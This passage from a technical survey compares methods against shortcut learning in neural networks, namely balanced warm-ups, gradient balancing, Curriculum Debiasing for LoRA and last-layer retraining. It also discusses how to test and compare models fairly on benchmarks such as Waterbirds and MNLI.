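Zhao and colleagues also tested the order of the data directly, on Colored MNIST with a share of 0.98. Each run lasted 200 epochs:

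| Epochs 1–100 | Epochs 101–200 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 73.6% |
| Consistent examples only | Gradient balancing | 80.9% |
| Contradicting examples only | Gradient balancing | 87.5% |
| Gradient balancing | Gradient balancing | 89.1% |

They conclude that balance matters at every stage. The second row also suggests that an early shortcut is hard to remove, since after 100 epochs of balanced gradients that network was still 8.2 points behind the one that had balanced gradients from the start.

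Neither ordered run began on balanced data, but the one that began with contradicting examples came close. With ten digits and ten colours, a balanced set has a shortcut share of 0.1, and a set of only contradicting images has a share of zero. Adding 133 consistent images to the 1,200 contradicting ones would have balanced them. The 1.6-point gap between the last two rows is therefore a rough estimate of how much worse it is to start with nearly balanced data than to use balanced data throughout. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the ordered runs varied.

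The test may be unfair to the balanced start, because 100 epochs on 2% of the images invites memorization, and a gradual expansion would move on to new images sooner. It also does not show whether the benefits of a good start last when training continues on unbalanced data, because the second half of every ordered run used balanced gradients. The two methods could be combined. An expansion schedule that balanced the gradients as it added data would no longer depend on the network retaining what it learned in the warm-up.

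Gradient balancing has a clearer advantage when contradicting examples are extremely rare. With only 30 of them among 60,000 images, it reached 53.9%, compared with 22.9% for fixed weights and 14.1% for ordinary training. A strictly balanced subset cannot exist here, because 30 examples can cover at most 30 of the 90 mismatched combinations of digit and colour. The method does little harm when the data have no shortcut. On Colored MNIST with random colours, the version that estimates which examples contradict the shortcut scored 96.8%, one point below ordinary training.

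### Moving from biased to unbiased examples

In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed Curriculum Debiasing, which reverses the order used by schedules that start with balanced data. They designed it for methods that tune only a few parameters, such as adapters and LoRA, which adds a small correction to some of a model's weight matrices.

Lee and colleagues' reason was that methods such as adapters and LoRA are slow to learn examples that contradict a shortcut. They tracked this on MNLI sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 1,807 of these pairs and the wrong one for 295. The fewer parameters adapters and LoRA had, the more slowly they learned the exceptions, whereas a model with all its parameters tuned learned them quickly. Lee and colleagues argue that models tuned with few parameters should first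 learn from easy examples, which also contain core features, and then move on to the exceptions.

The method draws a new training set in every epoch. It includes example $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \alpha\, p_i^{\,S}, \qquad S = \beta - \frac{2t}{T},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a small, shortcut-prone model gives to the correct label, $t$ is the current epoch and $T$ is the total number of epochs. With $\beta = 1$, the exponent $S$ falls from about 1 to −1. A positive exponent favours examples that the shortcut solves, zero treats all examples alike, and a negative exponent favours the exceptions.

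The table shows the rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ for a consistent example with $p = 0.9$ and a contradicting one with $p = 0.1$. It counts any value above 1 as certain inclusion. The last column assumes that 95% of the examples are of the consistent kind:

| Exponent $S$ | Consistent example | Contradicting example | Shortcut share of the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.994 |
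| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.950 |
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.909 |
| −1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.913 |

In this example, more than 90% of the examples at the "unbiased" end of the schedule are still consistent with the shortcut. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves out more of the consistent examples, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ their share ends at 68%.

The next table gives accuracy on each standard test, followed by accuracy on the challenge set where the shortcut fails. Llama-3.2-1B is a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, of which LoRA tuned the equivalent of 0.03%:

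| Model and tuning | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, all parameters | 84.6 / 62.5 | 85.6 / 63.2 | 91.0 / 33.4 |
| BERT, adapters | 82.6 / 52.5 | 86.5 / 56.8 | 89.4 / 34.5 |
| BERT, adapters with Curriculum Debiasing | 84.1 / 64.1 | 87.2 / 63.8 | 90.5 / 39.7 |
| Llama, all parameters | 87.8 / 67.8 | 88.1 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 37.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 86.0 / 61.3 | 89.9 / 65.2 | 89.1 / 44.6 |
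| Llama, LoRA with Curriculum Debiasing | 86.3 / 65.1 | 89.9 / 67.3 | 89.5 / 49.9 |

The schedule raised every challenge score without lowering any standard score. The largest gain was on HANS with BERT adapters, from 52.5% to 64.1%. Since guessing would give 50% on HANS, the ordinary adapters had learned almost nothing beyond the shortcut. But part of this gain may come from choosing checkpoints by standard accuracy, because the ordinary adapters' HANS score was still improving after the chosen checkpoint.

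Lee and colleagues also tested a version that kept all the earlier examples and added harder ones, instead of drawing a new set each time. Its accuracy on HANS was 50.7%, which they attribute to the constant repetition of easy examples. Progressive Data Expansion also accumulates examples, but the ones it repeats most come from a balanced subset, so the repetition should work against the shortcut. The failure is therefore a reason for caution about accumulating data from a biased start, but little evidence against accumulation when the start is balanced.

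The most direct challenge to a balanced start is a test of the reverse order with LoRA on Llama:

| Test | No curriculum | Biased to unbiased | Unbiased to biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| HANS | 61.3% | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| FEVER | 89.9% | 89.9% | 83.1% |
| Symmetric | 65.2% | 67.3% | 59.4% |

Moving from unbiased to biased examples did worse than no curriculum. But in the worked example above, this order would begin with a share of 0.91 instead of 0.5 and finish at 0.994, which is more biased than the original data. Progressive Data Expansion starts balanced and never exceeds the natural share, so a fairer test would begin at 0.5 and stop at 0.95.

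The effects of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ suggest that the end of the schedule matters more than the beginning. With $\beta = 1$, HANS accuracy was 69.4% at $\alpha = 0.1$, 64.1% at 0.5 and 51.2% at 1.0, where every example is certain to be included by the end. With $\alpha = 0.4$, lowering $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes the data less biased at both the start and the end, reduced HANS accuracy only from 65.8% to 63.4%. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5, which keeps the data biased for longer, reduced it to 52.9%. Lee and colleagues did not test a run that began with the natural mixture and moved towards the exceptions, so it is unclear how much the biased start contributes.

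Emphasizing exceptions from the beginning can also work better on the challenge set. In the same study, the reweighted adapters scored 50.9% on PAWS, compared with 39.7% for Curriculum Debiasing, but they scored 8.7 points lower than it on the standard test.

### Training on everything and balancing last

Last-layer retraining leaves the balancing until the rest of training is over. In the form that *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced in 2022, it has three steps:

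1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and freeze all the other layers.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set with equally many examples from every group.

The third step is a logistic regression, so it takes little computing time. In the original experiments, the balanced examples came from the validation data. The researchers repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which can remove unneeded features from the new layer.

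To see why this can work, suppose a network has one feature $h_c$ that responds to the bird and another, $h_s$, that responds to the background. Its score for "waterbird" is $w_c h_c + w_s h_s$. Ordinary training makes $w_s$ large. On balanced data, the background does not help predict the label, so the regression moves $w_s$ towards zero and relies on $h_c$ instead. The only requirement is that ordinary training has produced a usable $h_c$.

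The researchers tested this premise on versions of Waterbirds with different shortcut shares. They then measured worst-group accuracy on normal test images and on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut share 0.50 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Shortcut share 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Shortcut share 1.00 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
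| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network given no contradicting images during this training could recognize birds once the misleading background was gone. But these networks had already been trained on a large collection of other photographs, which could account for some of that ability.

A second test used smaller networks without pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder picture in the bottom half, such as a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could identify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked for bottom halves showing other digits or clothing, but not for cars and trucks. Ordinary training can therefore fail to learn a difficult core feature when the shortcut has no exceptions.

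### What later work found about the premise

The 2025 paper *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* examined why the method sometimes helps even when the retraining data are unbalanced. Its experiments varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first stage and for retraining. Retraining generally improved on ordinary training only when the retraining data were better balanced than the first-stage data. A network with a retrained last layer also had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained entirely on data with the retraining set's balance. The two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

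The two-stage order thus seems to have no special benefit. But the result also counts against the argument that balance has to come first. If a last layer trained on balanced data can nearly match balanced training from the start, the earlier unbalanced training did little lasting damage to the features. However, all these networks were pretrained, and the pattern was less clear on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

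Accuracy can hide some of the damage. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how strongly each half of a two-part image affects the output. Their images combine a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut, with a photograph of an object, which determines the label. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image and recorded the change in the output. The core effect is the photograph's share of the total change:

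| Network | Core effect |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| Last layer retrained, with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Attention added before the last layer | 95.2% |
| Trained on data without the shortcut | 95.6% |

Retraining the last layer removed less than half of the excess influence of the digit. Chew and Wang trace the rest to the preceding step, which averages each feature over the whole image. The network's features respond to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, and averaging mixes the two, so the new last layer has to keep some of the digit's influence or lose information about the photograph. Replacing the average with an attention module, which learns how much weight to give each part of the image, almost removed the problem. Chew and Wang trained the module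 on balanced data after ordinary training, so this repair also leaves the balancing until last.

Le and colleagues found similar mixing in 2023, in networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The new layer still used some neurons that focused on the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues identified these neurons from activation maps, which they caution may not be accurate.

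A balanced start may still be useful, because an early balanced stage might keep the mixed features from forming. Training without the shortcut gave a core effect of 95.6%, but that network was trained on a full-sized dataset in which the digit predicted nothing, and a small balanced subset may not teach the core feature as well. On ordinary benchmarks, last-layer retraining and Progressive Data Expansion have similar scores. When a trained network already exists, retraining its last layer takes far less computation than starting again. If the result is still sensitive to the shortcut, the next step could be to retrain more of the network or to start again with balanced data.

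### When imbalance helps

Balanced data can also be the wrong place to learn a difficult rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five integers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest of the five is odd or even. They kept the shortcut share constant during each run and trained 30 networks per setting, each from a different random start. The table shows how many learned the true rule:

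| Network | Share 0.5 | Share 0.7 | Share 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, one attention head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| One layer, two heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

The largest network never learned the rule from balanced data but succeeded in 23 of 30 runs when 90% of the examples were consistent with the shortcut. One-layer networks did not benefit in this way. Two-layer, two-head networks had the same result with another shortcut, whether the first number is odd or even. They succeeded in no runs when 50% of the examples were consistent with that shortcut and in 23 runs when 90% were.

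Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut has to saturate first. The network quickly learns it, after which the consistent examples have almost no loss and barely affect the weights. The contradicting examples still have a high loss. Their average gradient becomes at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

times as large, where $\alpha$ is the shortcut share, or nine times at a share of 0.9. A two-layer network has enough capacity to use this signal to build a second solution, while a one-layer network stays on the shortcut. In the largest networks, the measured ratio at the end of training was 16.8 on average. It was 0.99 on balanced data.

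This explanation is incomplete. At a share of 0.9, consistent examples outnumber contradicting ones by nine to one, so a gradient nine times larger on each contradicting example only makes the two groups' total gradients equal in size. The totals are also equal on balanced data, where the network failed. The higher ratio of 16.8 varied by ±12.7 between runs, and it was measured at the end of training, so it could be a result of learning the rule instead of its cause. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

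Another possible explanation for the same measurements is that learning the shortcut taught the networks part of the true rule. To use the shortcut, a network has to learn which numbers are odd, and it also needs to know this to tell whether the sum is odd. Chou and Hoang measured how well the attention heads' outputs distinguished odd from even numbers, with a maximum possible value of 0.867. In the largest networks, the value was 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, compared with 0.29 at the corresponding point on balanced data. On balanced data, knowing four of the five numbers barely helps predict the label, so the network gets little reward for partial progress. Learning to recognize lakes as a shortcut for identifying ducks does not teach a network anything comparable about ducks.

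Chou and Hoang also used a lenient criterion for success. They checked the networks every 100 epochs for 15,000 epochs and counted a run if the network classified all 2,048 contradicting test examples correctly at any check, even if it failed later. When they increased the weight decay, 21 of the 30 largest networks met the criterion at a share of 0.9, but 15 of them then went back to relying almost completely on the shortcut, and only six kept the true rule. Someone using such a network would need contradicting test data to know when to stop training.

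Two further experiments limit how widely the result applies. With integers between 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 19, all ten of the largest networks learned the rule at every share, including 0.5. The 16,384 training examples are equivalent to about 10% of the possible sequences in this version and about 0.5% in the original. In a version with three labels, based on the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, a one-layer network did better than every two-layer network when the shortcut was the largest number. Balanced data hurt performance more consistently across the harder tasks than a second layer improved it.

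Chou and Hoang did not test an expansion schedule or any other method for reducing reliance on shortcuts. An expansion schedule would start with balanced data, where the two-layer networks failed, then raise the shortcut share towards the values where they succeeded. Starting with balanced data might only delay learning, or might leave the weights in a state that makes the rule harder to find. The experiment shows that balance alone is not enough, even with over 16,000 examples.

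### Which conditions favour which order

A balanced start is most useful when the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut but still learnable from the balanced subset. If the core feature is easier, the network may learn it first without help, as in the model of Fazla and Hashemi. If it is much harder, such as the sum of five numbers, the network may learn nothing useful from the warm-up. Measuring accuracy on new balanced examples before expanding the data would show whether this has happened.

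Two results suggest that a balanced start matters more for small networks. In the first odd-or-even task, only the one-layer, one-head network did best on balanced data. In Harwani and Zheng's experiments, early training had the strongest lasting effects on small networks. However, neither study tested a balanced start followed by expansion, and the three-label task shows that depth alone is a poor predictor of how much a balanced start matters.

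A pretrained network may already represent the core feature, as the Waterbirds networks did, so it makes sense to try last-layer retraining first. The case for balancing earlier is stronger without pretraining, especially if the shortcut has almost no exceptions and the core feature is complex.

Models tuned through a small number of parameters, as with adapters and LoRA, learn exceptions slowly, so a short balanced warm-up could end before they have learned much from it. Curriculum Debiasing is the best-tested order for this situation. Its results may not hold when all the parameters are trained, because models trained that way learned the exceptions quickly in the same study.

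The best method depends partly on how many examples contradict the shortcut. When there are a few hundred, as in Waterbirds, a pretrained network can learn a good deal from a balanced subset. When there are only a few dozen spread over many classes, gradient balancing is more practical because it uses the whole dataset. When there are none, both methods fail, and someone has to collect or construct the missing examples. Le and colleagues constructed examples for their balanced retraining set by adding coloured patches to 60 images of malignant lesions.

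## Testing whether the finished model still relies on the shortcut

A worst-group score from one selected checkpoint is weak evidence about the finished model, whatever the training order, because the checkpoint may come from early in the run, before most of the unbalanced data was added, as in the 2023 experiments with Progressive Data Expansion.

### A test procedure

1. Before training, decide when the run will end, ideally after the full dataset is in use, and how to choose a checkpoint.
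2. After the warm-up and after every addition, measure accuracy on each group in the validation data. Record the shortcut share and the number of distinct training examples so far.
3. Report the last checkpoint beside the selected one, with the number of distinct examples each had seen.
4. Test both on data where the shortcut is absent, such as birds on plain grey, and on data where it is reversed, with every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.
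5. Repeat with several random seeds, drawing a new balanced subset each time.

Accuracy can jump between epochs, so the last checkpoint may be unusually good or bad. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) therefore averages each group's error over the last ten epochs.

Reversed data can reveal a network that uses the background only when the bird is hard to recognize. Suppose two networks recognize the bird in 80% of images. For the rest, one guesses and the other follows the background:

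| Test images | Guesses when unsure | Follows the background when unsure | Background only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut share 0.95 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Shortcut absent | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Shortcut reversed | 90% | 80% | 0% |

The first two networks have the same average score on balanced images and on images without the shortcut. Only testing on reversed images, or scoring each group separately, shows that the second network relies on the shortcut.

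Groups can also differ in ways unrelated to the shortcut, for instance if the waterbirds shown on land are species that are harder to identify. A stricter test pastes the same bird onto both backgrounds and counts how often the prediction changes. This kind of test also works beyond classifiers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an AI agent on factual questions that came with a particular cue and usually required a web search. When the paper added the cue to a mathematics question that required running code, the agent searched the web.

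### Comparison runs

If the schedule beats ordinary training, the gain could come from the balanced start, the added data, the learning-rate cut or the choice of checkpoint. Four comparison runs help separate these causes. Each should use the same number of updates, the same learning-rate cut at the same update, and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint:

| Comparison run | If it matches the schedule | If the schedule does better |
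| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced subset alone | The added data contributed nothing measurable | The added data helped |
| All remaining data at once after the warm-up | Gradual expansion is unnecessary | The pace of expansion matters |
| All data from the start, with equal draws from every group | Balanced sampling is enough | Something about the schedule helps beyond balance |
| Random subset of equal size, expanded in the same way | Growing the dataset explains the gain | The balanced start matters |

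A random sample of 224 Waterbirds images would contain about 11 that contradict the shortcut, including two or three of waterbirds on land. If the schedule does better than training on the balanced subset alone at the selected checkpoint but not at the last one, the network benefited from some of the new data and then lost that benefit as more was added.

These comparisons need more runs than most papers report. In Deng and colleagues' results, training on the balanced subset alone gave a spread of ±2.3 points on Waterbirds. If that is a standard deviation and both methods vary this much, detecting a 3.4-point difference with 80% probability takes about 8 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 22.

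### Sampling error

The smallest Waterbirds test groups have 642 images each. For a score of 90.3%, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.903 \times 0.097}{642}} \approx \pm 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points either way. The ±0.3 that Deng and colleagues report measures only the variation between training runs. Every run uses the same 642 test images, so training more networks does not remove this error.

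The schedule's 3.4-point lead over the balanced subset alone amounts to 22 images. If the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be 3.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. But both methods classify the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. If $b$ images are right only with the first method and $c$ only with the second, the margin for $n$ images is

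$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 42$ and $c = 20$, this is 2.4 points, and the lead is larger than the margin. Readers can do this calculation only if a paper releases its predictions for individual images.

Taking the lowest group score biases the result slightly downward. If two groups of 642 images both have a true accuracy of 90%, the lower of their measured scores will be about 89.3% on average. The worst group can differ between methods, so *Out of Spuriousity* also reports accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples, which is the same for every method.

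Smaller groups make the problem much worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting networks that already relied on a shortcut. On one version of CelebA, two of the methods scored 55.8% and 52.1% on the worst group. That group had 165 test images, so the scores correspond to 92 and 86 correct answers, and each has a margin of error of 7.6 points.

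### Choosing a checkpoint on a few validation images

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. If it has the same proportion of waterbirds as the test set, about 133 of them are waterbirds on land. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for that group is 5.1 percentage points.

Selecting the checkpoint with the best validation score causes two problems when the scores are noisy. First, the best score is usually too high. If ten checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best would score about 94% on average. Second, the selected checkpoint may be the wrong one. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 88% would beat one with 91% about one time in five. Both problems are smaller in practice because checkpoints from the same run share many of their mistakes. A separate test set corrects the inflated score but not a wrong choice of checkpoint.

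Most of Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images from each small group, so a network that is right half the time gets both right in one case out of four. They call model selection on such data "inherently unreliable". Overall validation accuracy was no more reliable, because the validation data had the same shortcut as the training data. One network for detecting cancer in tissue images scored 99.0% on validation data but 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on its worst group.

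### Why published baselines disagree

GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7% in the paper by Deng and colleagues and 78.6% in the one by Barbalau. For ordinary training on CelebA, the scores are 45.0% and 62.6%. Barbalau's baselines match the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which used a different protocol:

| | Deng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GroupDRO learning rate, Waterbirds | 0.00001 | Random search from 0.0001 to 0.01 |
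| GroupDRO weight decay, Waterbirds | 1 | Not among the searched settings |
| Training length, Waterbirds | Best checkpoint after 92 epochs | 5,000 updates, or 67 to 133 epochs |
| CivilComments training set | 269,038 comments | 148,304 comments |

Deng and colleagues trained GroupDRO with a learning rate ten times lower than the minimum in the benchmark's search, so the search could not have found their settings. When they used the schedule's much higher learning rate and much weaker weight decay, GroupDRO scored only 77.3%, close to the benchmark's score. The differences in learning rate and weight decay are therefore the most likely cause of the 8.1-point gap.

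Part of the CelebA gap comes from model selection, which can use group labels even though ordinary training does not. In the benchmark, ordinary training scored 62.6% when selection used worst-group accuracy and 57.6% when it used only worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label the model predicts least accurately. Yang and colleagues also picked the best of 16 random settings for each method. Deng and colleagues chose checkpoints on validation data too, but they do not list their settings for ordinary training, so the remaining 12.6 points are unexplained.

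The average accuracies are not comparable either. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, the two papers report similar worst-group accuracies, 70.0% and 69.1%, but their averages are 97.1% and 84.1%. The 97.1% cannot be an unweighted average over the test set. Getting 30% of the worst group's 642 images wrong means at least 193 errors among the 5,794 test images, which limits the unweighted average to 96.7%. Deng and colleagues must have weighted the groups, probably by their proportions in the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did.

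A fair comparison would run both methods in the same code, with equal tuning effort and the same selection rule, instead of copying scores from earlier papers.

### Signs of failure

If accuracy is low in every group after the warm-up, the network has not learned the core feature. Its accuracy on the warm-up images helps identify the cause. If the network classifies those images correctly but fails on new ones, it has probably memorized the warm-up images and needs a larger balanced subset. If it fails on the warm-up images too, the warm-up may be too short, the learning rate may be unsuitable, or the core feature may be too hard to learn from balanced data.

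A balanced stage can also have little effect if the network has already memorized the images. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layers of most of their networks on 32 balanced images from the original training data. Most of these networks already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On one artificial dataset, the average accuracy over the four groups rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%.

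If accuracy suddenly falls on the contradicting groups and rises on the consistent groups after an addition, the network may have started using the shortcut. The addition may have been too large or too unbalanced, or a restarted optimizer may have restored a high learning rate. Repeating the step from the checkpoint before the addition, first with fewer new examples and then with a lower learning rate, can help identify the cause. On Waterbirds, another possible cause is that the contradicting images run out after about 38 additions of ten. A fall of a few points may just be noise, and counting how many individual predictions changed can help check this.

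A slow drift over many additions is harder to interpret because several properties of the data change together. Waterbirds goes from half landbirds in the warm-up set to 77% in the full dataset, while the shortcut share rises from 0.5 to 0.95. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the landbird majority acted as a second shortcut in a network without pretraining, which at first gave every image the same label. The pattern across groups helps to separate the two causes:

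| Groups that lose accuracy | Groups that gain | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water | The other two | The background |
| Both waterbird groups | Both landbird groups | The growing majority of landbirds |
| All four | None | Unstable training or overfitting |

The same paper found that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label strengthens. A drift caused by the background may therefore speed up as the shortcut share rises, so a run that ends early could miss most of it.

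### When the shortcut is unknown

Without group labels, even choosing a checkpoint is difficult. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), many methods did worse than ordinary training on CelebA when models were selected by average validation accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy is a better guide. Across six datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points when selecting by overall accuracy. But worst-class accuracy works only if the shortcut hurts one class more than the other. If 98% of the validation examples in both classes follow the shortcut, a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores 98% on each class.

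*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* splits the validation data into inferred subsets with different proportions of rare examples, then selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst subset. The subsets do not have to match the true groups exactly.

Other work tries to identify the shortcut itself. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this for text classifiers:

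1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word, as rules that a program can check.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Among examples where a pattern points to the wrong label, the method checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
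4. A language model edits the text to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the method measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

The last two steps are needed because a pattern can predict the label in the data without affecting the model. On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six. On a sentiment task, the models relied on none of the patterns that had passed the statistical tests. One could test an expansion schedule by measuring the effect of removing each pattern, once after the warm-up and again at the end. A growing effect would mean that the network had come to rely on the pattern during the expansion.

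*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses errors to find shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions wrong, and human reviewers attributed 194 of the errors to shortcuts. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. With only ten images per group, a model that guesses right half the time would meet this threshold by chance in 13% of cases, so some of the 124 may be false alarms. The method also needs test data in which the shortcut fails often enough to cause errors.

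Delzer and Bender tested a third approach, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. The method labelled the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. When the shortcut was gender in CelebA, it produced no usable groups and often sorted the images by background colour instead. They suspect that background colour had become another shortcut in their small sample, but they had no labels for it and could not measure its effect.
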